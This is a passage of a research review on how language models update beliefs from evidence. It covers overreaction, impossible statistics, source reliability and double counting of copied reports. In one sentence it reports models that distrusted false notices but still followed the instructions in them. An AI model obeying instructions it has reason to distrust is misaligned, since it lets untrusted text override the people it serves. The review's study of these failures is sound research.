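An extreme result from a small sample can also mislead a model because it arrived last. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on searches for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few experiments and received the results. Another model read the first model's written reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be part of the best solution.

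The researchers could detect overreaction without knowing the correct beliefs. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it expected to become less confident, it would already have done so. On average, the movement in its beliefs, measured as the sum of squared changes, also equals the fall in its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Suppose an agent's belief jumps from 50% to 95% and then falls back to 80%. Its movement is 0.45² + 0.15², or 0.225, but its uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, or by only 0.09. Repeated excess movement of this kind is a sign of overreaction.

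By both measures, all five models overreacted to new results, whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave them generic labels or removed the chemistry. Errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent appear to overreact, so Akke and colleagues corrected for those errors. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. That alone isn't a mistake, since the first data should usually change beliefs most.

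Each batch contained 3, 5 or 10 experiments, but the number was fixed for each dataset, so batch size varied along with the chemistry. The study therefore can't show whether the models overreacted more to smaller batches or to more extreme results. Akke and colleagues mention an earlier card-drawing experiment in which models overreacted to weak signals, as people did in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021).

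Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with city latitudes shows how strongly a model can react to contrary evidence. The prompt stated the advising model's supposed accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how far Gemma 3 12B's confidence should move. When Gemma was not shown its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. For example, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A change 2.58 times as large would lower it to 37%, and Gemma would switch answers.

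Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma advice on two-option questions and varied the adviser's accuracy, which affects how much the advice should count. An adviser who is right 50% of the time provides no information on such questions, yet Gemma usually switched answers when one disagreed and its initial confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was 60% accurate, Gemma usually switched below 92%, although it should have switched only below 60%. Some of this was instability, since Gemma sometimes changed its answer without any advice when its first answer was hidden from it. The study did not vary sample size, and the advice was a choice between two answers, so it could not be more or less extreme.

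### Crossing extremity with sample size

No published experiment seems to have independently varied how extreme a poll result, rating or benchmark score is and how many observations it is based on, then compared a model's estimates with the correct ones. Li and colleagues came close with coin tosses. Bini and colleagues used textbook questions to test only whether models know that small samples vary more.

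A suitable experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could tell a model that earlier chatbots' true pass rates averaged 80%, with a spread that gives this average the same weight as 50 tests of a new chatbot. They would then give the model one new chatbot's result and ask for its true pass rate. The table shows the correct answers.

| Result | From 20 tests | From 100 tests | From 1,000 tests |
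|---|---|---|---|
| 60% passed | 74.3% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| 80% passed | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 95% passed | 84.3% | 90.0% | 94.3% |

Extra tests should lower the estimate in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second and raise it in the third. A model that ignores sample size would give the same estimate throughout each row. One biased towards large numbers, as the models choosing teammates and products may have been, would give higher estimates towards the right in every row. A model that pulls all its answers towards 50% would give an estimate below 60% in the first row, where the estimate should be above 60%.

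The experiment should also ask models to choose between pairs such as 19 of 20 and 880 of 1,000, since a model might estimate well but choose badly. Varying the average pass rate for earlier systems would show whether a model always prefers the larger sample. If that average is 90%, the chatbot that passed 19 of 20 is the better choice. Researchers could also present the same numbers as polls or product ratings, and test each version with and without written reasoning.

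## Impossible statistics in a discussion among sources

The experiments so far tested how models use evidence when its amount is stated correctly. But a report can misstate its interval, and one that is falsely narrow gives the finding far too much weight. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice statistics that couldn't have come from the study described, and whether noticing them changes the models' estimates.

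### Four sources and one estimate

In this experiment, a model acts as the assistant in a workplace chat. Four sources give different figures for the same quantity, and a colleague asks the model for its best estimate. In the retention scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers stay with a company. In the marketing scenario, a team wants to know the return on each dollar of advertising. In the health scenario, a county health department wants to know what share of residents have an infection.

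The sources are a senior colleague, an institution such as a bank or state laboratory, an outside party such as an advertising agency, and an in-house analyst. Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the figure, and their main results come from threads in which the analyst disagrees with everyone else. In one thread about retention, the analyst reports 75% while the others report 45%, 48% and 45%.

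The analyst's message takes six forms. One gives little more than the figure. Three describe a sound method and add valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. The other two use technical terms from a method that doesn't suit the task, one with statistics and one without. In the retention scenario, the sound method is an analysis of 18 months of records on 2,400 accounts. The version with valid statistics has a 95% interval of 72% to 78%. The version with impossible statistics has the same wording, but its interval is 74.97% to 75.03%, followed by a tiny P value.

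Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. They also varied which sources agreed, whether sources had a conflict of interest, and whether the senior colleague's message signalled seniority. This made 2,304 versions of each scenario, and each model answered every version 20 times.

### Why the numbers are impossible

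For a share of 75% measured in 2,400 accounts, the standard error is

SE = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088

or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so it should span about 3.5 points, from 73.3% to 76.7%. The impossible interval spans 0.06 points, which makes it 58 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would take about 8 million accounts. The valid interval is wider than the formula requires, which is fine because the analyst also corrected for making several comparisons.

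Anyone who accepted the impossible interval would be badly misled. It is a hundredth as wide as the valid one, so its apparent precision (inverse variance) is 10,000 times as great.

The marketing flaw takes more knowledge to spot. The analyst ran an experiment in 14 media markets. A permutation test would compare the real result with the results from every other way of splitting those markets into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 possible splits, including the real one, so the P value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The P value is 0.00003 in the impossible message and 0.006 in the valid one.

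In the health scenario, the analyst combines wastewater samples with clinical data. The impossible message reports a correlation of 0.97 instead of 0.71. Random error in two measurements limits how closely they can correlate, and Pradhan and Goley put the maximum for such data at about 0.75. The highest published correlations are about 0.87.

These two flaws are less clear-cut than the retention one. The marketing message contains no mention of a permutation test. Its 95% interval for the return runs from 3.1 to 5.3, so the estimate of 4.2 is about 7.5 standard errors from zero. The usual conversion would give a P value far below 0.00003, so the "valid" P value of 0.006 fits the interval worse than the "impossible" one. A correlation of 0.97 is implausible, but chance or overfitting could produce it. Only the retention flaw can be shown by simple arithmetic on the numbers in the message,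 and it is the only one that changes the width of the analyst's interval.

### The source preference index

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with the source preference index:

index = (e − c) / (a − c)

Here e is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals that average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure.

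In one health thread, the analyst reports that 10.5% of residents are infected, while the others report 2.5%, 3.0% and 2.8%, an average of 2.77%. Opus 4.5 estimated 8.5%, so the index is (8.5 − 2.77)/(10.5 − 2.77), or 0.74. If a model's estimate is a weighted average of the analyst's figure and the others' average, the index is the weight on the analyst's figure. Weighting all four sources equally would give an index of 0.25.

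The index can't be compared with a correct value, because the other sources report no standard errors. The sources also disagree by far more than chance would explain, so at least one must be biased or measuring something else. Pradhan and Goley can still compare threads that differ only in the analyst's message.

When the analyst stood alone, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.45 compared with the bare claim. Unsuitable technical terms raised it very little, so jargon alone does not explain the increase. Seniority and conflicts of interest also had little effect.

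The main result is that adding impossible statistics to a sound method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should have added no influence. Arguably, they should even have reduced it, since an impossible number suggests a mistake in the analysis.

The mere presence of numbers can also sway people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged evidence documents that did not name their sources, and some found those with statistics more credible. Pradhan and Goley suggest that people, unlike models, stop trusting precise but recognisably impossible numbers, but they tested only models.

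### Which flaws the models could find

The models might have credited impossible statistics because they couldn't tell that anything was wrong. To check, Pradhan and Goley showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to look for problems as a statistical reviewer. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so they had another model count only the reviews that identified the specific flaw.

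| Model | Retention interval | Marketing P value | Health correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

The models rarely found the marketing flaw, so their failure to discount the flawed evidence in the discussion shows that they didn't know about the flaw, not that they knew and didn't act on it. The same is true of GPT-5.4 in the health scenario. The other results are better evidence that models can find a flaw and still not act on it.

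The 74% is an average over scenarios with very different results. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the total influence in each scenario. For each source, they measured how far the average estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure. They then divided the movement for the analyst by the total for all four sources, so equal influence would give 25%. The table shows the analyst's share when the method was sound.

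| Model | Retention, no statistics | Retention, valid | Retention, impossible | Health, no statistics | Health, valid | Health, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
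| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra influence for the impossible interval. These three models met Pradhan and Goley's own standard. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave the analyst between half and two thirds as much extra influence for the impossible interval as for the valid one, although they nearly always identified the flaw when given the message alone.

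Every model gave impossible statistics more influence than valid ones in the health scenario, and at least as much in the marketing scenario. A reader who took the numbers at face value would do the same, because a correlation of 0.97 looks more impressive than one of 0.71. The clearest failures are Opus and Sonnet in the health scenario. Both identified the flaw at least 96% of the time when they saw the message alone, but in a discussion the impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence.

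Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. This ruled out anchoring on the analyst's exact figure as the explanation. Across the three scenarios, models chose an analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. But in the retention scenario, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when there were no statistics and only 52% when the interval was impossible. So at least one model could trust a source less after detecting a flaw, if the flaw was plain enough.

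### Noticing a flaw and endorsing the source

The models' written reasoning shows what they did between reading the statistics and giving an estimate. Pradhan and Goley had Haiku 4.5 classify the reasoning of five models. They left out GPT-5.4 because its reasoning is hidden.

When the statistics were impossible, the models questioned them in 12% to 29% of retention threads, but in no more than about 6% of marketing and health threads. When they did question them, they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of retention threads, at least 84% of marketing threads and 32% to 96% of health threads.

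The 8.5% health estimate used above to calculate the index came from one of these cases. Opus first wrote that the correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting". It then said it had given the analyst the most weight, partly because of the strong cross-validation, citing the same 0.97. In a retention thread, Qwen called the interval almost too precise, assumed it was correct anyway and adopted the analyst's 75%. When Opus reviewed a retention message by itself, it had worked out the standard error of 0.0088 and concluded that the interval was about 50 times too narrow.

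Endorsing a source after questioning its interval can be reasonable. An analyst who studied 2,400 accounts and mistyped the interval may still have a better figure than a senior colleague's hunch. The mistake is to let the faulty statistic add to the analyst's influence, and these counts of endorsements don't measure whether that happened. The counts are also approximate. A person who classified 100 of the same cases disagreed with Haiku on 19 of them about whether the model had questioned the statistic.

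Other studies have found similar gaps between noticing a problem and acting on it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models judging definitions with essential words removed sometimes noticed a possible problem but accepted the definition anyway. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes models that expressed distrust of false notices but still followed the instructions in them. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), older models often answered faulty science questions without objecting, although the results suggest they may have been able to recognise the faults.

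### Signals inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. They averaged each model's activity over threads with a sound method and over threads with an unsuitable one, then used the difference between the two averages to build a probe, which classifies new threads. If a probe built on one scenario also works on another, the model probably represents the distinction generally rather than just reacting to particular words.

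A probe's score is how often it ranks a pair of threads, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing gives 50%. When Pradhan and Goley tested probes for a sound method on a different scenario, they scored 83% in Qwen and 92% in OLMo. Most of this performance remained after the effects of message length and the density of technical terms were removed. Probes for valid statistics scored only 52% and 56%. The models' signal for whether a message contained statistics carried over between scenarios better than their signal for whether those statistics were valid.

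When the models saw the analyst's message alone, probes for valid statistics scored 87% and 88%. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can represent numerical validity but that this signal disappears when the models combine sources. The evidence for a general signal is weaker than these scores suggest, because the scoring counted a consistently reversed ranking as a success. For example, a probe built on the health scenario scored 100% on the retention pairs by ranking every one the wrong way round. A general signal of impossibility shouldn't reverse between scenarios. The probes may instead have responded to surface features such as long strings of decimals, which appear in the impossible retention and marketing messages but not in the health ones.

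Some of the signal also remained during synthesis. In OLMo, a probe built and tested within the retention scenario still separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly. The models' activity could still differ between the two kinds of interval within a scenario, but the distinction no longer carried over from one scenario to another.

To test how the analyst's message influences the answer, Pradhan and Goley scrambled Qwen's internal representation of the message, then restored it one layer at a time to see when the estimate recovered. The pattern of recovery was nearly the same whether the statistics were valid or impossible. No part of the model they examined consistently pushed the estimate away from the analyst when the statistics were impossible. The message also had much less effect when other sources agreed with the analyst.

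These tests didn't include written reasoning, so they measure only a model's first reaction. But reasoning doesn't seem to correct that reaction. Pradhan and Goley ran the discussions with reasoning on and off in the four models that allow both, and in both modes impossible statistics had, on average, about as much influence as valid ones.

Training may be part of the reason. Pradhan and Goley compared four versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. The difference in index between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 in the earliest version to 0.61 in the latest, while that between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn to associate the language of sound methods with good sources, but get little practice at spotting impossible statistics because published statistics are almost always consistent.

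*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a check of about 250,000 P values in psychology, in which a program called statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. A paper can contain many P values, though, so most of them may still be correct. A model also learns little from uncorrected errors, because nothing in the text marks them as wrong.

### Asking models to check the statistics

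If models can find a flaw but don't look for it, an instruction to look might help. Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions, all in threads where the analyst stood alone. The general instruction was to think carefully and evaluate the sources critically. The statistical instruction was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that were not. The checklist was to ask whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study, and to give less weight to sources that failed. The checklist named the kinds of flaw they had planted, so they treated it as a best case, not a practical defence.

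The general instruction had little effect. The statistical instruction made every model give less weight to impossible statistics, but it also reduced the weight given to valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism. Their figures for the source preference index only partly support that conclusion.

| Model | Valid, no instruction | Impossible, no instruction | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
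|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist helped models tell good statistics from bad: the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. General distrust would have lowered both figures. It would not have created a gap where there had been almost none, as happened in Opus, or made valid statistics more influential, as happened in Haiku, Qwen and OLMo. However, the checklist also led Opus and Sonnet to give much less weight to an analyst who had done nothing wrong.

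The models criticised every message when acting as reviewers, so any instruction to look for faults would probably make them distrust sound evidence as well as unsound. To discount only the bad statistics, a model has to do the calculation and use the result to judge them.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this distinction directly. Simulated users challenged the answers of seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If H is the share of rightful challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrongful ones, its discrimination is

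d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that goes from accepting 90% of rightful and 60% of wrongful challenges to accepting 60% and 22% has become more stubborn, but its d′ is still about 1.0. An instruction to change an answer only when a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change mainly made models more or less willing to concede. It improved discrimination in only one of the seven.

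Research on AI reviewers supports this. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), models often reported an error in both the faulty and the correct version of a clinical note. In about 38% of those failures on one test, they had picked out the sentence that differed but misjudged it. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues found that adding an integrity check made AI reviewers raise more warnings but also accept more papers.

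Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got a more encouraging result with two older open models. Telling them to cross-check claims raised the share of planted errors they found in research papers from 12% to 22%. But Alharbi didn't test that instruction on papers without planted errors, so it may also have produced more false alarms.

### Newer models and honest intervals

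The models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment are no longer the newest, and no one seems to have repeated it with their successors. Basta and colleagues found that only the two GPT-6 models in their study distinguished well between justified and unjustified challenges, which suggests that newer models may be better at this. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports a similar improvement on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions phrased in real technical terms. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%. GPT-5.4 rejected 48%. However, all the questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores, and it lowered them in several model families.

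Crediting an impossible interval is also a different failure from misjudging a valid one. A model could weight valid intervals correctly without ever checking whether they were possible, or catch every impossible interval and still treat a study of 150 people like one of 2,400. In Pradhan and Goley's retention threads, the valid interval always had about the same width, so the threads can't show how a model responds to real changes in precision.

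Research on genuine differences in precision has mostly used simpler evidence, such as Ma and colleagues' noisy images and Li and colleagues' coin tosses. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the authority of the source and the quality of studies on health claims, from a small pilot to a large randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, increasing only the source's authority moved the models further. But the studies differed in design as well as size, and Qi and Lerman did not vary confidence intervals.

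The workplace thread could be adapted to test how models respond to precision that the sample supports. The sources would need to differ by only a few points, so that chance could explain the disagreement, and each would need an interval that matched its sample. Suppose the other sources together put retention at 72%, with a standard error of 2 points, and the analyst reports 75%. If the analyst studied 2,400 accounts, the source preference index should be 0.84 and the estimate 74.5%. If the analyst studied 150 accounts, giving a standard error of 3.5 points, the index should be 0.24 and the estimate 72.7%. Including some threads with an impossible interval would show whether a model that responds correctly to precision also checks that the stated precision is possible.

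## Source reliability and repeated reports

Many of the claims an official reads come without an uncertainty interval. A newspaper, a consultant or a regional office may report only that a programme worked. The official should weigh one such report by how often its source is right, and the next by whether it adds new evidence.

### The likelihood ratio of a source

Suppose the official wants to know whether the job-training programme raised employment at all, and starts out thinking yes and no equally likely. A source that is right 95% of the time, whatever the true answer, reports that it did. The chance of that report was 95% if the programme worked and 5% if it didn't. The ratio of these chances, 19, is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by it gives new odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

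For a source that is right 55% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 55/45, or 1.22, so a belief held at 50% should rise only to 55%. An official who began at 10% should go to 68% after a report from the source that is right 95% of the time, but only to 12% after a report from the 55% source. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so it would take 15 independent reports from 55% sources to outweigh one opposing report from the 95% source.

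Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum with one term per source, and *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) combines sources this way. A source that carries no information adds a term of about zero, so nobody has to choose a weight for it. The sum is correct only if the sources' errors are independent given the true answer.

Wu's formula uses two rates for each source because overall accuracy can be misleading. If recessions come once a decade, a forecaster who predicts "no recession" every year is right 90% of the time. But the forecast is the same whether or not a recession is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

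### Source types and news outlets

When a prompt contains no record of a source's accuracy, a model can judge the source only by its name or type. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

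This ranking may be sensible, but the experiment can't show whether the models gave each source the right weight, because invented sources have no true accuracy. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 real news outlets with published reliability ratings. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans held a certain view in a given year. They then told the model that one of the outlets had reported a particular figure, and asked the question again. The figure was either correct or between a third of and three times the correct value.

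When the question and the size of the error were the same, the models moved further for the more reliable of two outlets only 51% to 52% of the time. Across all trials, the size of the move had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models did no better, though the newest model tested was GPT-5.

Such a result could mean that the models don't know which outlets are reliable, or that they know but don't use that knowledge. To find out which, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The models' ratings correlated 0.41 with the published ones, so they knew something about the outlets but far from everything. The amount they changed their answers correlated 0.46 with their own ratings, which suggests that they also didn't fully use what they knew. The 0.46 is harder to interpret. Even a perfect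 reasoner would not reach 1, because how far an answer should move also depends on how far the new figure is from the old answer.

Asking for a rating first did help a little. It raised the correlation with published reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09.

### Records stated in the prompt

A model needs no background knowledge about a source if the prompt states the source's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two observers contradict each other and later checks have confirmed one observer's past reports more often than the other's. In separate requests, they asked 13 models which observer had the better record and which account to accept. They then swapped the two records. If nothing else favours either observer, the swap should reverse every choice, a change of 100 percentage points.

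| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

All six models could tell which observer had the better record, but they differed widely in how much this record affected their choices. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to whether the reports rested on independent evidence. GPT-6 Sol's small figure in the last column may not mean that it ignores independence, because a model that always sides with the observer who has the better record can't respond to anything else in a forced choice.

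Instructions can narrow this gap. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding a principle for weighting evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points, compared with a structured record of the evidence alone. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable gain.

Asking a model to choose between two observers can't show whether it moves its belief by the right amount. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts from an invented village and asked for their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100. One forecaster had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. If the river is as likely to rise as to fall, a model should have 90% belief in a new forecast from someone who is right 90% of the time, and 50% belief in one from someone who is right half the time. The two beliefs should therefore differ by 40 points, or by about 36 if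 the accuracy estimates are moved slightly towards 50% to allow for the short record.

The models' gaps ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to the target at 37.8, but GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, had a gap of only 19.3. All six models recalled which forecaster was better, so the small gaps again reflect how they used the record.

Guan then had the forecasters explain other events in the village. For example, a forecaster might blame a recurring summer fever on goat pens or on spirits from a burial ground. In five of the six models, the better forecasting record raised the model's belief in natural explanations by 18 to 30 points, but raised its belief in spiritual ones by at most 6. This was not only because the models found spirits implausible. When the prompt described a village where spirits exist, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and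 GPT-5 still gave the record much less weight for spiritual explanations than for natural ones, although the difference disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

None of these answers is clearly wrong, because skill at reading a river is little evidence of knowledge about fevers and perhaps no evidence of knowledge about spirits. But the models' judgments of a source's credibility depended more on the subject than people's do. In an earlier study of 24 countries, people found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. When Guan gave the models the same statements, most judged the spiritual leader more credible.

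### Weighting economic forecasters

*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (Ren and Wang, 2025) tested whether a model can use forecasters' real track records. The European Central Bank regularly asks professional forecasters to predict growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. Ren and Wang gave a Qwen model these forecasts and the true values from the past three quarters, and told it to weight each forecaster by past accuracy, correct for forecasters who react late and take recent trends into account. They compared its combined forecast with the simple average, which is notoriously hard to beat.

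One year ahead, the model's errors were about 11% smaller than those of the simple average. Most of the gain came from growth forecasts, and there was no significant gain for inflation. Two years ahead, the overall difference was about 6% and not statistically significant. With DeepSeek in place of Qwen, the gain one year ahead was smaller and only marginally significant, and the forecasts two years ahead were, if anything, worse than the average.

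Weighting by record may not have produced the improvement. When Ren and Wang removed that instruction, the gain fell to about 4% and was no longer significant, but removing either of the other two instructions had much the same effect. A record of three quarters is also too short to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, so the correct weights may have been nearly equal. Since the prompt gave the date of each forecast, the model may have used the published outcome from its training data.

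### What another report adds

Professional forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction, which limits how much a large panel can add. Suppose k reports estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent reports would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows that k dependent reports are worth

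n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who published it in 1985.

With ρ = 0.5, six reports are worth 6/3.5, or 1.7 independent ones. Sixty are worth 1.97, and no number can be worth more than 2, because n approaches 1/ρ as k grows. Two forecasters whose errors are unrelated are therefore more informative together than any number of equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so they add nothing to the original.

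Treating dependent reports as independent is called double counting. If the official's chatbot finds three papers about the northern trial and counts them as three trials, the pooled estimate rises only from 3.3 to 3.7 points, but its standard error falls from 1.4 to 1.0. The official gets almost the same answer with too much confidence, and nothing in the answer shows the mistake. If the chatbot instead counts the small pilot three times, the pilot's share of the weight rises from 2% to 6%, and the estimate rises from 3.3 to 4.0 points.

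People make this mistake too. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), which Shao and colleagues cite, found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether the reports behind it drew on several primary sources or only one. This was true even right after they had said that agreement among independent sources is more believable. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes experiments in which many people treated estimates that partly shared a source as if they were independent.

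### Copies, rewordings and second papers

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since their sample contained only about 28% of the collection and their software missed rewritten copies. Of the 150 matched pairs they examined, 123 were real copies, mostly news-agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

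They then showed four models false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true. The last two columns cover the cases where a note explained that the reports all came from one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
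| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

Models err when they accept a claim more often after three copies of a report than after one. This increase was large in Llama and Phi-4, and the note about copies had no significant effect on either. Accepting the claim is not in itself an error here, because the models could not have known that it was false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

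Metales and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that followed the note most consistently. But three copies should count as one report, so the note should have returned the model's acceptance rate to 64%, the rate for one report. Instead, the rate fell to zero. The overcorrection was smaller when the model could also answer "unsure". It then accepted 11% of claims when given one report, and none when given three copies with the note.

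It is unclear whether models respond to the number of sources or to repeated text. Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, which suggests that it responds to the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues found the opposite in a group of models that also included Llama 3.2 3B. They set one government agency against two social media accounts that agreed with each other. When each account had its own table of facts, the models' preference shifted towards the accounts by an average of 34 percentage points. Repeating a single account's table shifted it by 30 points, but naming both accounts above one table shifted it by only 6. The models in that experiment had to choose between conflicting facts, whereas Metales and colleagues' models saw no opposing report.

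The models in both studies are fairly old or small, but a stronger one made a similar mistake with medical papers. A clinical trial often produces several papers, and Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models would count them as separate trials. In one case, the evidence for a migraine drug came from a report of a trial called STRIVE. When GPT-5.5 was given a later STRIVE paper alongside a report of a different trial, it identified the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it had to combine the first report with the later STRIVE paper, it marked the later paper as independent support in all five attempts.

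The same thing happened in the two other original cases about shared trials. In two later cases, adding study identifiers and an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none. GPT-5.5 still gave credit to the independent trial. However, these are only five cases, and the results for other models were mixed.

Another defence is to remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, then showed Phi-4 only one report from each group of copies. Phi-4 then accepted 9% of the false claims, down from 57–67%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Comparing the wording detected none of the rewritten copies. Checking whether a later article mentioned any new names caught most of the copies that language models had rewritten, but only 17% of the real articles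 that drew on the same source.

### When counting each source once backfires

Telling a model to count each source only once is a simple remedy that is right for copies but wrong when several reports from one source each contain some new evidence. For example, a laboratory that repeats a measurement on fresh samples may make some of the same errors each time and some different ones.

Shao and colleagues designed a test in which such reports have an exact correct answer. A statement has a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75% of being true. Two sources each issue three reports about it, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. They varied the dependence between reports from the same source, measured as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is. At a correlation of 0, the three reports err independently even though they share a source, while at 1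 they always agree. The prompt included all these figures.

The table shows what the answer should be if the starting probability is 50% and all six reports say the statement is true.

| Dependence | Three reports are worth | Correct probability | Counting each source once | Counting all six reports fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 reports | 97.6% | 77.5% | 97.6% |
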